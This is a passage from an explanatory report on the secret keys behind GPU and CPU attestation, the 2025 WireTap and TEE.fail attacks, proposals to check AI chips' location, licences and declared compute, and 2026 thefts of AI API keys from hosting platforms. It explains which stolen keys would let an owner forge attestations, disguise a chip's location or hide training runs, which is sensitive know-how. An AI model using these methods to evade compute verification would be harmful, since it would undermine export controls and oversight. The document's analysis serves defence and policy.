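4. It sends a fresh random number, and the GPU returns a report that includes this number and carries a signature by the attestation key. The report has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and settings. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. For those versions, the verifier downloads reference values from another NVIDIA service. These are the hashes that an unaltered GPU should report. The files have signatures and a certificate chain of their own, which the verifier also checks against a root certificate it already has.
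6. It compares the hashes in the report with the reference values. If they all match, the hospital can switch the GPU into the state in which it accepts work.

When the firmware changes, the GPU derives a new attestation key and certifies it with the device identity key. Unlike Intel, NVIDIA does not have to recompute the chip's keys, so it does not need to keep a copy of the device identity key for this purpose.

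It is unclear whether NVIDIA has kept copies of the private key. Gu and colleagues report that the key is stored in the GPU's fuses and that only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. They do not report whether the GPU or a factory machine generated it, and they note that NVIDIA leaves many technical details of the system undefined. NVIDIA's documentation of its attestation services does not settle the question either. If the GPU generated the key pair and released only the public key, there is no archive to steal, but if a factory machine generated it, a copy of the private key existed outside the chip at least briefly.

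### Chips that make their own keys

NVIDIA has published more about the BlueField-3, a network processor for data centres. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the company loads one device certificate during production, and the device generates further certificates each time it starts. The last of these certifies the key that signs its reports. NVIDIA therefore has no reason to store that signing key, but the new certificates are only as trustworthy as the production key above them in the chain. The device can also hold a customer's own certificate chain, so a large customer can identify its devices through a certificate authority it runs itself.

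Caliptra, an open chip-security design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, gives owners some protection if the factory's secrets leak. The chip derives a first identity key from a secret set at the factory. The owner can later burn its own random bits into separate fuses, and the chip mixes these with the factory secret to derive a second identity key. A thief who copied every factory secret could compute the first key but not the second.

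An owner using this feature should record the genuine second key in its own files before any leak, because a thief who can compute the first key can also use it to certify a false second key. The feature offers less protection against the owner, who could compute both keys if it knew the random bits and obtained the leaked factory secret. That would matter to a regulator or foreign government that wanted to use the chip to check the owner's statements.

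### The central secrets behind NVIDIA's check

A verifier that follows the full procedure relies on NVIDIA for both reference values and revocation information. A customer can also leave the whole check to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which, according to NVIDIA, examines the GPU's evidence and returns a signed token with the result. The services for reference values, revocation and remote attestation each depend on at least one signing key, besides the certificate authorities' keys.

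| Secret | What NVIDIA uses it for | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Root authority's key | Certifying the authorities below it | Create a false authority for GPUs |
| Model and provisioner authorities' keys | Certifying the next level down, ending with individual GPUs | Obtain certificates for GPUs that do not exist |
| Firmware signing key | Approving firmware that GPUs may load | Get GPUs to load altered firmware |
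| Reference-value signing key | Approving the hashes that verifiers expect | Get verifiers to accept the hashes of altered firmware |
| Revocation service's key | Signing answers about certificates | Make a revoked certificate appear valid |
| Remote service's token key | Signing the results of checks | Produce a passing result without any GPU |

Some attacks would require more than one of these secrets. To run altered firmware on a genuine GPU and still pass the full check, a thief would need the firmware key to load the firmware and the reference-value key to get its hashes accepted. Needing both keys adds protection only if NVIDIA stores them where one intrusion cannot reach both. A thief with the provisioner key would need neither, because an imaginary GPU certified with that key can report whatever hashes the verifier expects. The revocation service could catch imaginary GPUs if it approved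 only certificates in NVIDIA's production records, as DigiNotar's server eventually did with DigiNotar's records.

The token key most resembles the Microsoft key that Storm-0558 stole. A customer who relies on tokens does not check the GPU's certificates or hashes, so a forged token would bypass every other safeguard in the table. NVIDIA runs the service in an attested enclave in the cloud, which should make it harder for the cloud company's staff to copy the key. The enclave's safety depends on its host's security.

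The service also creates a record that could help detect fraud. NVIDIA collects the IP address of each request and the unique identity of the GPU, partly for security. It could notice if the same GPU appeared to be in several data centres at once, which a verifier running alone in one virtual machine could not do.

### Separate authorities for each factory

NVIDIA has published how it divides the certificate authority for the switch trays that connect GPUs to one another. Each tray contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The tray's attestation key is derived from the TPM's internal secrets, and the private key is stored in the TPM. NVIDIA certifies the attestation key.

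NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* lists three levels of certificate authority. A dedicated internal service manages the root key. The root certifies an intermediate authority at NVIDIA's headquarters, which certifies the factory authorities, and those certify individual trays. NVIDIA states that each factory has multiple authorities.

Suppose 20 factory authorities had each certified 5,000 trays. If a thief copied one authority's key, NVIDIA could revoke that authority, and the other 95,000 trays would keep their valid certificates. If a single authority had certified all 100,000 trays, every tray would need a new certificate. A thief with a factory authority's key could not create another factory authority, because that requires a key kept at headquarters.

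Until NVIDIA discovered the theft, the thief could use one stolen key to certify any number of nonexistent trays. Dividing the authorities therefore reduces the harm to honest customers from revocation much more than it reduces the number of false identities. A verifier could limit the thief's opportunities by accepting certificates only from the factories that supplied its own equipment. Several authorities in one factory add little protection if an intruder can reach all of them, as one did at DigiNotar.

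The H100's certificate chain also has a provisioner level, so NVIDIA may divide its GPU authorities in a similar way. Gu and colleagues do not report how many provisioner authorities there are or where NVIDIA keeps their keys.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat attestation without stealing anything from a manufacturer. They announced the first attack, WireTap, on 30 September. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they took a signing key from a server with Intel's SGX and used it to forge reports that passed Intel's own checking software. TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the result to newer servers with TDX. The equipment for each attack cost less than $1,000.

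*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes extracting the certification key from a fully updated Intel machine with Intel's highest trust status. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without any of the protection it is supposed to confirm. To do this, they defeated the processor's attestation, then presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. They did not report taking a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The combined check depends on Intel's keys as well as NVIDIA's, so an attacker with an Intel key can defeat it even if NVIDIA's keys are safe.

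On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program running in a protected virtual machine, but they did not report extracting the processor's own attestation key.

According to The Hacker News, AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that such attacks were out of scope. The outlet reported no reply from NVIDIA and no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the researchers' demonstrations. Chuang and colleagues wrote that, according to Intel, a software update could not fix the weakness in current processors.

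Intel's reply is consistent with its earlier statements. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the memory protection in its large servers would stop only some attacks on the hardware. But they also said the technology was meant to let data centre owners tell customers that "you don't have to trust us". These owners have the easiest physical access to the servers. If the technology does not resist physical attacks, customers still have to trust the owners to prevent them and not to carry them out.

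Large cloud companies have strong reasons to protect their machines. The Ritual engineer's essay points to armed guards and biometric checks at Google's data centres and argues that a hardware attack there would be difficult to hide. These measures defend well against outsiders, and probably against most employees. They are much weaker when the owner itself wants to deceive the verifier, which is the case that proposals for checking declared computing must consider.

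### What one key from one machine can do

If verifiers accept any genuine chip, one stolen attestation key is enough to fake attestations from many machines. Suppose the owner of 1,000 unprotected servers extracts the certification key from one genuine processor. Every server can then use a copy of the key to impersonate that processor, and each attestation, checked alone, has a valid signature and certificate.

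This scheme's weakness is that all 1,000 servers have the same identity. A verifier can detect the repetition by keeping a list of the processors it has admitted or by sharing records with other verifiers. AMD's keys for cloud companies make detection harder because many legitimate machines sign with the same key.

One key can also be enough to defeat a system that uses attestation to decide who receives a secret. The Secret blockchain stored the same master key in an enclave on every validator machine. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key from one machine they controlled, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network.

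Adding independent operators can make a false result easier to catch when they all run the same calculation, because one honest operator can reveal it. But if they all hold the same secret, each added operator is another place from which it can leak. If each of 100 operators has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain projects have responded by checking where the hardware is and admitting only listed processors in secure places. Intel has also published a way for a data centre operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so the old statement no longer applies and a key stolen before the reset fails the check. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the system was optional and its tools had not yet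 shipped. The system helps customers who trust the operator, but a dishonest operator could sign the statement and then attack the machine.

### Revoking one chip or a whole series

If a verifier learns that someone has taken the key from one GPU, NVIDIA can revoke that GPU's certificate and leave the others valid, because verifiers ask the revocation service about individual certificates. For Intel's multi-processor servers, the registration service also checks each processor's certificate. If Intel has revoked the processors as well as the server, the owner cannot regain Intel's approval just by resetting the platform keys.

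AMD's published certificate format is less suited to revoking a single chip. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, but AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so such a list can revoke the authority for a whole processor generation but not one chip. Verifiers would have to keep their own list of rejected chip identifiers, which is possible because the ordinary chip certificate includes the chip's identifier. AMD could also refuse to issue new certificates for the chip, but those it had already issued remain valid for seven years.

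Discovering that a key has been extracted is often harder than revoking it. RSA's customers wanted to know whether a thief had their seeds, but an owner who extracts a key from his own server to cheat will not report it, and the machine may show no sign of damage. After a revocation, he can extract a key from another server with the same weakness. He loses the use of one processor with each revocation, and honest owners lose nothing, so how well revocation deters cheating depends on how quickly verifiers notice the extraction.

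The reverse is true if someone steals an authority's signing key from the manufacturer. Revoking one certificate, the authority's, makes the stolen key useless, but it also invalidates the certificates of every legitimate chip under that authority. Those chips don't need to be replaced, because their private keys are still secret and a new authority can certify them again.

Issuing new certificates would not help if someone stole the secrets built into the chips, for example by taking Intel's copies of the provisioning root keys. The thief could compute the same signing keys as the genuine processors, and a verifier could not tell the thief's signatures from theirs. Updates would not stop a thief who had the root secrets, who could compute the updated keys too. As with SecurID tokens, the owners would have to replace the hardware or find another way to identify it, but a server processor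 can cost thousands of dollars.

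## Proposals to verify AI chips and declared computing, 2023 to 2026

A hospital that checks a rented GPU's signature is protecting its own data. Governments and researchers want to use the same kind of signature to check the GPU's owner, who may have smuggled the chip or used it to train a larger AI model than declared. The owner keeps the chip in their own building, where they can tamper with it.

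Proposals to verify AI chips would confirm which country a chip is in and whether a data centre has the chips it declared. Under some proposals, chips would also run only with a licence, or provide evidence for compute declarations, in which AI developers state what chips they have and what they used them for. In early December 2026 the United States was close to requiring some check against smuggling for exported AI chips. Plans for licensing chips and for checking declarations with evidence from the chips were still mostly research designs.

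### The Chip Security Act

US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers bring them in through other countries. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill of that name, cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad, to reliably detect whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options include timing a chip's replies to signals,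 inspecting the site, and having a US-headquartered company certify that it controls the chips.

The bill therefore does not commit the government to relying on any particular secret. An inspector can count the chips in a rack without a key, and stealing all of NVIDIA's keys would not change the count. But the draft requires only "periodic" visits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. That is a fair criticism of scheduled visits, but the quoted wording would not stop Commerce from requiring surprise ones.

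Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a July 2026 move to add the bill and two other export measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another.

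Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in the negotiations. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report of 3 December that he had signalled his support for the first time. A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott had agreed to attach all three bills, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the final text within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore very likely to reach a vote but was not yet law, and its final wording could still differ from the March version.

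The other two bills do not deal with verification. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of NVIDIA Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper by Brass and Aarne from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the leading method for checking where a chip is. The method relies on the time a signal takes to travel.

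An exporter might have permission to sell GPUs to a company in Singapore. To check a GPU's location, a trusted server in Singapore sends it a fresh random number. The GPU signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 124 miles in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 0.8 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most about 100 miles, 50 in each direction, so the GPU is within about 50 miles. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A chip in the right place may therefore need several attempts to pass, and a slow reply does not prove that someone has moved the chip.

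The Center for AI Safety says this method is accurate to about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from mainland China, which is more than a thousand miles away, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. The method also cannot show who is using the chip over the internet.

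The method depends on the private key in each GPU. If a copy of that key exists outside the GPU, the server measures the distance to whoever has the copy, and the GPU could be in another country. SecurID had the same weakness, because a correct tokencode proved only that somebody knew the seed. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

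The damage from a leaked key would depend on where it came from. An owner who takes the key from one GPU can disguise the location of that GPU. Disguising all 140,000 chips in the smuggling estimate would require taking the key from each one, because a verifier that keeps records would notice many chips with the same identity. If the maker kept copies of its chips' keys, a single theft could supply all of them. It is not publicly known whether NVIDIA keeps such copies.

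The timing servers also need signing keys so that a regulator can trust their measurements. The company or agency running the servers would keep those keys, and anyone who stole one could forge results for any chip without knowing the chip's own key.

### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does

NVIDIA already offers software that checks both identity and location. It first described the product, later named Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service that customers install to monitor the health of their GPUs. NVIDIA stressed that the software could read data from the machines but not change how they worked. The company told Wccftech that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in.

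On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. Voltgrid News pointed out that NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a customer who refused.

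According to NVIDIA's technical description of Fleet Intelligence, the identity check runs daily or at the customer's request. A program on the customer's server collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which sends a pass or fail result to Fleet Intelligence. The customer can view the result in an inventory of its GPUs or download it as a report.

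Suppose a neocloud has declared 1,000 GPUs. If 1,000 different identities pass each morning, an auditor has good evidence that the declared chips exist and are switched on. If only 990 pass, the auditor can ask about the other ten. A pass does not show which building a GPU is in, so the auditor also needs the location check. The system checks location using data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA also visits customers' sites after delivery, which can resolve questions about location that the delay data leaves open.

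Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin models. For a Hopper chip, the auditor has to rely on reports from a monitoring program that runs on a server the neocloud controls. NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but this doesn't prove to an auditor that a particular customer is running an unaltered copy.

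NVIDIA holds all the main secrets that the identity check depends on, except the private key in each GPU, and it also runs the inventory. An auditor who relies on the reports can independently detect a theft of NVIDIA's keys only by inspecting the chips in person.

NVIDIA's decision to require the tool weakens the argument that location checks are impractical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a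 request to confirm his account. But the company now has the software running on a large number of chips, though it has published no results on how well the software works against an owner who is trying to deceive it.

### Licensing a chip to run

A location check can reveal that a chip has disappeared, but the smuggler can still use it. With licensing, the chip would stop working when its license expired.

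Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a design for this, called offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. A firmware update would add a check and a regulator's public key to the chip. The owner asks the regulator for a licence, and the regulator signs a short file that might read "GPU 4711, licence 12, 90 days". The owner loads the file into the GPU, which verifies the signature, confirms that the licence is for this GPU and that nobody has used it before, and starts counting the 90 days. When they run out, the GPU stops working until it gets licence 13. A licence could cover a certain amount of computing instead of a period.

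This works only if the chip rejects unsigned firmware, blocks a return to older versions that lack the licence check, and keeps the count in secure memory that the owner cannot reset. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 probably has all three features. He said an owner with the right equipment could still defeat the system by attacking the hardware, but thought this would be expensive and difficult to repeat on thousands of chips.

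The design handles secrets better than SecurID did. The GPU holds only the regulator's public key, so neither an owner who opens his GPU nor a thief who copies the regulator's list of chips can make a licence. If each chip instead had its own secret unlocking code, the regulator would have to store those codes, much as RSA stored its seeds.

That leaves the regulator's signing key as the central secret. A thief who had it could license any number of smuggled chips. Revocation would be unusually difficult, because an offline chip cannot check whether the regulator has revoked the key. The regulator would have to deliver new firmware with a new public key to every chip. Honest owners would install it, but smugglers would keep the old firmware, which would still accept the thief's licences. RSA could not change the seeds in its customers' tokens remotely either, but those customers, unlike smugglers,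 had good reason to want new ones.

Honest owners could also lose the use of their chips. If the regulator stopped signing with the stolen key before the new firmware was ready, their licences would expire without being renewed. A company with 10,000 GPUs on 90-day licences, with renewals spread evenly over time, would lose about 111 GPUs a day and have none working after 90 days. Longer licences would allow more time to recover, but would also let smuggled chips run longer.

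### Checking compute declarations

The United States and the European Union have both required AI developers to report large training runs, but without requiring evidence from the chips. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required US companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations.

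A developer can get below such a limit by leaving out a fairly small part of what it used. Suppose it trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25,

which is just above the European threshold. If the developer declares only 9,000 of the chips, the total falls to 0.93 × 10^25 and it has nothing to report.

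In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check that AI chips are used only for declared training runs. While a chip trains a model, its firmware occasionally records a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The hash identifies the weights without revealing them. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their logs. For every hash, the developer has to point to a declared run that produced those weights. To make sure the developer has not invented the run, the inspectors repeat parts of the training on computers both sides trust and check that they get the same results.

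Inspectors need to examine only a small sample of chips. If the developer secretly used 500 of a data centre's 10,000 chips, each chip chosen at random has a 95% chance of not being one of them. If inspectors examine 60 chips, the chance of missing all 500 is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Shavit also wanted governments to track who owns chips, because inspectors can't sample from a data centre they don't know about.

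The logs are reliable only if the keys that protect them stay secret. A developer with a copy of a chip's key could sign a false log for that chip. One with the maker's firmware signing key could load firmware that never recorded the secret run, and could do so on all 500 chips. Inspectors would then find nothing suspicious however many chips they examined, and the calculation above would not hold, because it assumes that every log is accurate.

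RSA had good reason to protect its customers' seeds, but under an international agreement the company holding the signing keys might be on the side of the country under inspection. If the United States and China agreed to limit training and used chips to check each other, an American company would have certified most of the chips in American data centres. Even if nobody stole the keys, China would have to worry that the US government could tell the company to certify chips that do not exist or approve firmware that gives false reports. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

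*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed with this distrust in mind. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the work going into and out of the chip and check it against a set of rules. One rule might limit the total computing in a training run. The second processor could then sign a statement that the run had stayed within the limit, without revealing the model or the data, or it could block work that broke the rule. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would make the device unusable or erase its secrets. The design would be open, so that rival countries could check it for hidden features.

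The rules are "flexible" because the parties could update them after the chips were in use. This adds another powerful secret to those in Shavit's proposal, the key that approves new rules. The chip maker could hold that key in ordinary commercial use. Under a treaty, neither side could safely let the other hold it, so an international body or several governments jointly would have to. The maker would still certify each device's own key, and a device's signed statements would be worthless if the factory had let that key leak before sealing the enclosure.

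### NVIDIA's objection and the reply

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's main objection in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a control built into a chip to disable it remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He wrote that good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can bring down the whole system, and that a kill switch creates such a weakness in hardware that also runs medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

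His concern had some basis in what lawmakers were considering. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relays a report that the bill as introduced left room for remote kill switches. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* describes an idea for a bill to stop diverted chips from starting up.

The Center for AI Safety replied that the bill requires none of this. It argued that a timing check uses the attestation GPUs already have, needs only a software update, and cannot slow a chip down or turn it off, so a smuggled GPU would keep working. The company would hold the location data and tell the government only if it found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The group also noted that NVIDIA itself had distinguished optional software under the user's control from a hardware backdoor.

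This answers the objection for location and identity checks. Reber did not mention location checks, and NVIDIA has since made them a condition for some of its customers. But the group overstates its case in two places. It says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.) A chipmaker could still add such a mechanism voluntarily, and another law could require it. The group also argues that a software-based check introduces no new hardware vulnerabilities. That may be true, but the check gives smugglers a new reason to steal keys that previously mattered mainly to customers with confidential data.

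NVIDIA and the Center for AI Safety disagree about whether the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993, is a relevant precedent. The government kept the means to decrypt each chip's messages, and NVIDIA cites the chip as a lesson in centralised weakness. The Center for AI Safety answers that a location check gives nobody access to data. Clipper is a rather poor example of the danger NVIDIA describes. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade the government's access but did not expose the stored keys. The theft from RSA would have supported NVIDIA's argument better, because thieves broke into a company that held secrets for many others. Neither NVIDIA nor the Center for AI Safety mentions it, and the research proposals are not known to cite it either. The comparison between those proposals and RSA is an inference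 from how the systems work.

Much of the disagreement is about what a thief could do with each key. Some keys would let a thief fake compliance, which is bad for the regulator but leaves honest owners' chips running, while others would let a thief stop chips that people depend on.

| Secret | Likely keeper | Could a thief fake compliance? | Could a thief stop working chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's private key | The chip, and possibly its maker | Yes, for that chip | No |
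| Certificate authority's key | Maker | Yes, with chips that do not exist | No |
| Timing server's key | Maker, or whoever runs the server | Yes, for any chip it checks | No |
| Licence-signing key | Regulator, or the maker on its behalf | Yes, with forged licences | Not directly |
| Firmware signing key | Maker | Yes, with firmware that ignores the rules | Yes, if he can get the firmware installed |
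| Key for updating the rules | Maker, international body or several governments | Yes, by loosening the rules | Yes, if he can get strict enough rules installed |
| Key to a remote kill switch | Government or maker | No | Yes |

NVIDIA's objection is strongest against the kill switch, because a thief would need only the key and a way to send the command. It also applies to licensing, because the regulator can stop a chip by refusing to sign its licence, and a foreign customer might fear the regulator more than a thief. A thief could not stop a chip by forging a licence, but an intruder could stop chips without stealing a key, by disrupting the regulator's computers so that it could not sign licences.

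The firmware signing key complicates NVIDIA's position, because the company has this key whether or not Congress passes the bill. Anyone who stole it could sign firmware that makes a GPU useless, but would still have to install that firmware on each machine. That is a considerable obstacle in well-run data centres, and it distinguishes the key from a kill switch. Leaving out a kill switch therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because any maker that can update its chips already holds a secret that could be used to disable them.

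## Credentials and keys for AI models, 2023 to 2026

A licence or kill switch in a chip would matter most to the chip's owner. Most people and companies that use AI models don't own these chips. They send requests over the internet to the company that runs the model, and its servers check a secret before answering.

"Model access key" is a loose name for several different secrets. An API key is a long random string that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whose account to charge. (API stands for application programming interface, the part of a service that other programs can call.) A login token does a similar job for somebody who has signed in, and normally expires after a while. Providers often use a signing key to produce login tokens, as Microsoft does for its mail service. A weight-decryption key decrypts the model's weights and is not meant for customers.

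| Secret | Who stores it, and in what form | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The customer, in readable form; the provider, which needs only a hash | Use the model at the customer's expense |
| Login token | The user's browser or program; the provider needs only a public key to check a signed one | Use one account until the token expires or the provider cancels it |
| Token-signing key | The provider's login system, ideally in a hardware security module | Create login tokens for every account that the key covers |
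| Weight-decryption key | The developer or a key service, and any server while it runs the model | Copy the model, if he also has the encrypted weights |

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treats API keys for public models as much less sensitive than keys for unreleased models or for models without their usual safeguards. A stolen key for a public model gives the thief free use of a service that any customer can buy, whereas a key for a model without safeguards lets him get answers that the developer would refuse to sell him.

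A stolen signing key can give access to more accounts than any single API key, as Storm-0558's use of Microsoft's key showed. Many companies let staff sign in to AI services through the same outside login system they use for mail. A thief with that system's signing key could forge logins that look valid to the AI provider, so the provider's own precautions would be little help.

### How a provider can check a key without keeping it

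A provider can handle an API key much as a website handles a password. The provider shows the customer the new key once and stores only a hash of it. A thief who copies the database can't use a hash as a key, because the provider would hash it again and find no match.

A thief who steals hashed passwords can still guess them. At a trillion guesses a second, he could try every password of eight lower-case letters, about 209 billion, in a fifth of a second. Finding a random 128-bit key at that rate would take about five billion billion years on average. Customers therefore don't have to replace their keys if a well-made table of hashes is stolen.

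SecurID seeds were also 128 bits long, but hashing could not protect them, because the server needed the seed itself to compute each tokencode. If the token had computed its codes from a hash of the seed instead, a thief who copied the hash could have computed every code.

A customer's software sends the whole API key with every request, so anyone who reads one request can use the key until somebody revokes it, whereas a stolen tokencode expires within a minute or so. Encryption protects the key on its way across the internet, but an intruder who controls the provider's live servers can still collect keys as they arrive.

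Providers also do not have to store keys as hashes, and customers cannot inspect the database to find out. The one outward sign that a provider does not hash them is that it can display an old key again, which means it must have kept the key in a recoverable form.

### Services that have to keep their customers' keys

Many companies call AI models through a gateway that passes requests to several providers, a platform that runs AI agents, or a hosting company that runs their whole application. Each of these services has to present the customer's key to the AI provider.

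Suppose a shop's chatbot uses an OpenAI model and runs on a hosting platform. The shop gives the platform its API key as an environment variable, a setting that the platform passes to a program when the program starts. The platform has to store the key itself, not just a hash of it, because OpenAI would reject the hash.

The platform can encrypt the stored key, and careful platforms do. But the chatbot may restart when nobody from the shop is there to unlock the key, so the platform must be able to decrypt it on its own. Encryption therefore protects the key from a thief who copies the database, but not from one who gains control of the systems that read it.

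These services are the closest counterpart in AI to RSA's store of seeds, because one company holds usable secrets for many customers. The platforms are worse off than RSA was in two ways. They need their customers' keys for as long as they serve them, while RSA could have deleted its seeds after delivery. An API key also usually works alone, while RSA's thieves still needed a user name and a PIN.

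A platform can at least limit who may read the keys. The hosting company Vercel (2026) lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back later. In April 2026 an intruder took over a Vercel employee's account, after a break-in at an outside AI tool the employee used, and decrypted customers' variables. Vercel identified only unmarked variables as stolen. Some part of the platform must still be able to recover a sensitive variable to supply it to the customer's program, but an intruder has fewer places from which to try to read it.

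Vercel did not say how many values were stolen. It told customers to replace every unmarked secret, and its examples included signing keys as well as API keys. A thief who found a customer's signing key among the stolen values could issue login tokens for that customer's users.

A company can end up storing its customers' credentials without intending to. Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company, learned in August 2025 that a breach at a supplier, Salesloft Drift, had let an outsider into its customer-support records. Customers asking for help may have pasted logs, access tokens or passwords into their messages, so Cloudflare had to tell them to treat anything they had shared this way as compromised.

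### Four thefts in 2026

Braintrust sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications, and it stores customers' API keys for AI models. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, it found that intruders had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts and could probably have reached those keys. It e-mailed the customers concerned the next day. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the incident affected one customer and that three more had suspicious jumps in their AI usage, but it does not give the number of keys.

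Braintrust could lock its own account within hours, but it could not replace the keys. The AI providers had issued them to the customers, so each customer had to revoke its own. Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool a company adopts "becomes a credential warehouse". That description is accurate for any tool that keeps recoverable keys, though his firm has an interest in saying so.

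#### Railway

The largest of the four thefts took place at Railway, another hosting company. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own account. An intruder got in at 07:28 UTC on 20 October through a flaw unknown to Railway, and obtained a credential meant only for building customers' applications. Another internal system accepted the same credential, much as Microsoft's mail service had accepted a key meant for consumer accounts. An alarm reached an engineer at 13:58, and by the evening the staff believed they had contained the attack. But the intruder had already copied Railway's source code and used what it revealed to go further. Railway removed the intruder at 09:24 the next morning, 26 hours after the break-in.

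By then he had decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) gives this figure as an upper limit because investigators could not tell which values he had recovered. The number of AI keys among them is therefore unknown. Some workspaces would have had none and others several.

Railway notified its customers about 11 hours after it removed the intruder. Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, advised all of them to replace every secret they had stored, whether or not the company thought they were affected. He also wrote that Railway had told the AI providers to revoke all the keys "proactively". An AI provider can disable a key at once because it checks each request on its own servers. RSA had nobody to ask for such help, since its customers ran their own servers and had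 to wait for new fobs. Cooper did not say when the AI providers acted.

The quick revocation may have interrupted some customers' use of AI models, because Railway had paused all deployments while it investigated and customers could not roll out new versions of their applications. Railway restored deployments for everyone only about 26 hours after the notice. A customer that lost its old key on Wednesday evening could get a new one from its AI provider in minutes, but may have had to wait until Thursday night to use it.

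TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues believe that the intruder was specifically seeking AI keys to sell to resellers for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it imitates the other model.

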